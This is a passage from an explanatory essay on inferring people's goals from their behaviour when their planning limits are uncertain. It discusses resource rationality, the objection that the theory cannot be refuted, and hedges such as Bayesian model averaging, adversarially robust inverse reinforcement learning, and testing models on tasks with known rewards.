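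We can build an equally bad case for her. Suppose one door leads to a room worth 1 point per step forever, and another leads to a room worth −1 point per step. She believes both lead to the bad room, so she takes the nearer one, which really does lead there. An observer who assumes she knows where both doors lead infers that she wants the bad room. If he then sends her there, she ends up with −9 points instead of 9, a loss of 18.

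So ignoring a construal can lead to serious errors, but showing this takes examples and simulations. In Rane and colleagues' maze simulations, reward-only inference assigned high probability to the wrong goal. These simulations are better evidence than the formula, though they don't show how often the problem arises elsewhere.

### Can resource rationality fit any behaviour?

Another danger is that an observer who assumes people allocate their thinking well may never find out he is wrong. If the driver ignores a cheap car park, he can say that thinking of it takes her too much effort. If she later remembers it when it would save her less, he can say that it took less effort that day. Critics object that a theory can explain any behaviour if the effort it assigns to thinking can be adjusted. The method is open to this objection because its last step lets the analyst revise the limits when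 a prediction fails.

Lieder and Griffiths proposed the theory partly to solve a similar problem, that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given behaviour. They narrow the choice by assuming that people allocate their limited resources well. They hold a person's constraints fixed while deriving the best mechanism, and redo the analysis only if the constraints change enough, for instance through exhaustion or brain development. This narrows the choice only if they determine the constraints from evidence other than the behaviour they are explaining.

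Some behaviour seems hard to explain however much effort we assume thinking takes, because people move in the opposite direction from the evidence. In an experiment that Batson published in 1975, people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God read an invented news report about letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted to fraud. Those who accepted the report as true came to hold their belief more strongly. Perception can also go against the evidence. When people lift a 250-gram box alone and then together with two 30-gram boxes, they report that the single box feels heavier than all three together.

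Saving effort could explain why someone's belief moves too little, but not why it moves the wrong way. The believers may have been protecting something they valued more than accuracy, such as their identity, but a modeller who adds this value only after seeing the result is doing what the critics complain about. The two objections also conflict with each other, because if the theory fitted everything, these cases couldn't count against it. A particular model with stated penalties for effort is easy to refute, even though the general framework is nearly impossible to refute.

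The best reply is therefore to fix the costs in advance and test the predictions on new tasks. Several of the studies of planning do this to different degrees:

- Chen and colleagues come closest, with their test on falling balls, but the Just-in-Time model that passed it describes a procedure that need not be the best available.
- Ho and colleagues fixed the penalty for each obstacle before their maze experiments, so they meet the standard for which obstacles people notice, but not for whether people balance effort against benefit.
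- The researchers who had people click through a spider's web inferred the costs from the clicks themselves, so only their predictions about the order of clicks come close.

Even when the costs are unknown, data can contradict the theory if the same costs have to explain several decisions, as in Caplin and Dean's test. This objection doesn't apply to models that estimate a search budget or planning depth without assuming that people choose it well, though these models can still be wrong about the limit.

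### Hedging against a wrong model

An observer who can't tell which limits somebody has doesn't need to bet on one model. He can treat the model as another unknown, give each candidate a prior probability and average over them:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(R)\sum_{m} P(m)\; P(\text{actions} \mid R, m)$$

Each m is a model of how she plans. In the lunch example, he could give the short-sighted model and the noise model a probability of one half each. The table compares this observer's average log loss with that of the others.

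| What the observer assumes | She is short-sighted | She plans perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and ignores her choice | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Random error | 1.66 | 1.10 |
| Short-sightedness | 0.51 | 2.06 |
| Even odds on the two models | 0.71 | 1.15 |

Averaging is never the best choice here, but it avoids both bad results. The noise model belongs on the list because it makes the observer less confident when a detailed model is wrong. He also learns about her planning as he goes. If she stops at the stall, he becomes 94% sure that she is short-sighted, which would help him interpret her next choice.

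Averaging helps little if every model on the list is wrong in the same way. The observer can check for this by simulating behaviour from each model and seeing whether the agent's actual behaviour would be unusual under all of them. If it would, he should ask her what she wants or gather other evidence before acting on the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend examining learned rewards carefully, combining IRL with other sources of data, and allowing for errors in the reward when choosing actions.

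Viano and colleagues make the learner cautious by training it against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst possible move. In simulated grids, this method did better than standard IRL when the expert's environment differed a lot from the learner's, but sometimes did slightly worse when the difference was small. The user has to choose how often the opponent takes control, which requires a rough idea of how large the mismatch is.

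The most direct safeguard is to test the models on tasks where the observer knows the reward. He could pay people for points in a driving game, hide the points from each model and see which models recover them from the driving alone. Checking only whether a model predicts the next action isn't enough, because Shah and colleagues' best predictor inferred almost worthless rewards. If a detailed model can't recover the points better than the noise model, he has no reason to trust it on tasks where he doesn't know the reward. The game should also include options that people might overlook on a real trip, because a model can pass easily if every good route is easy to see.
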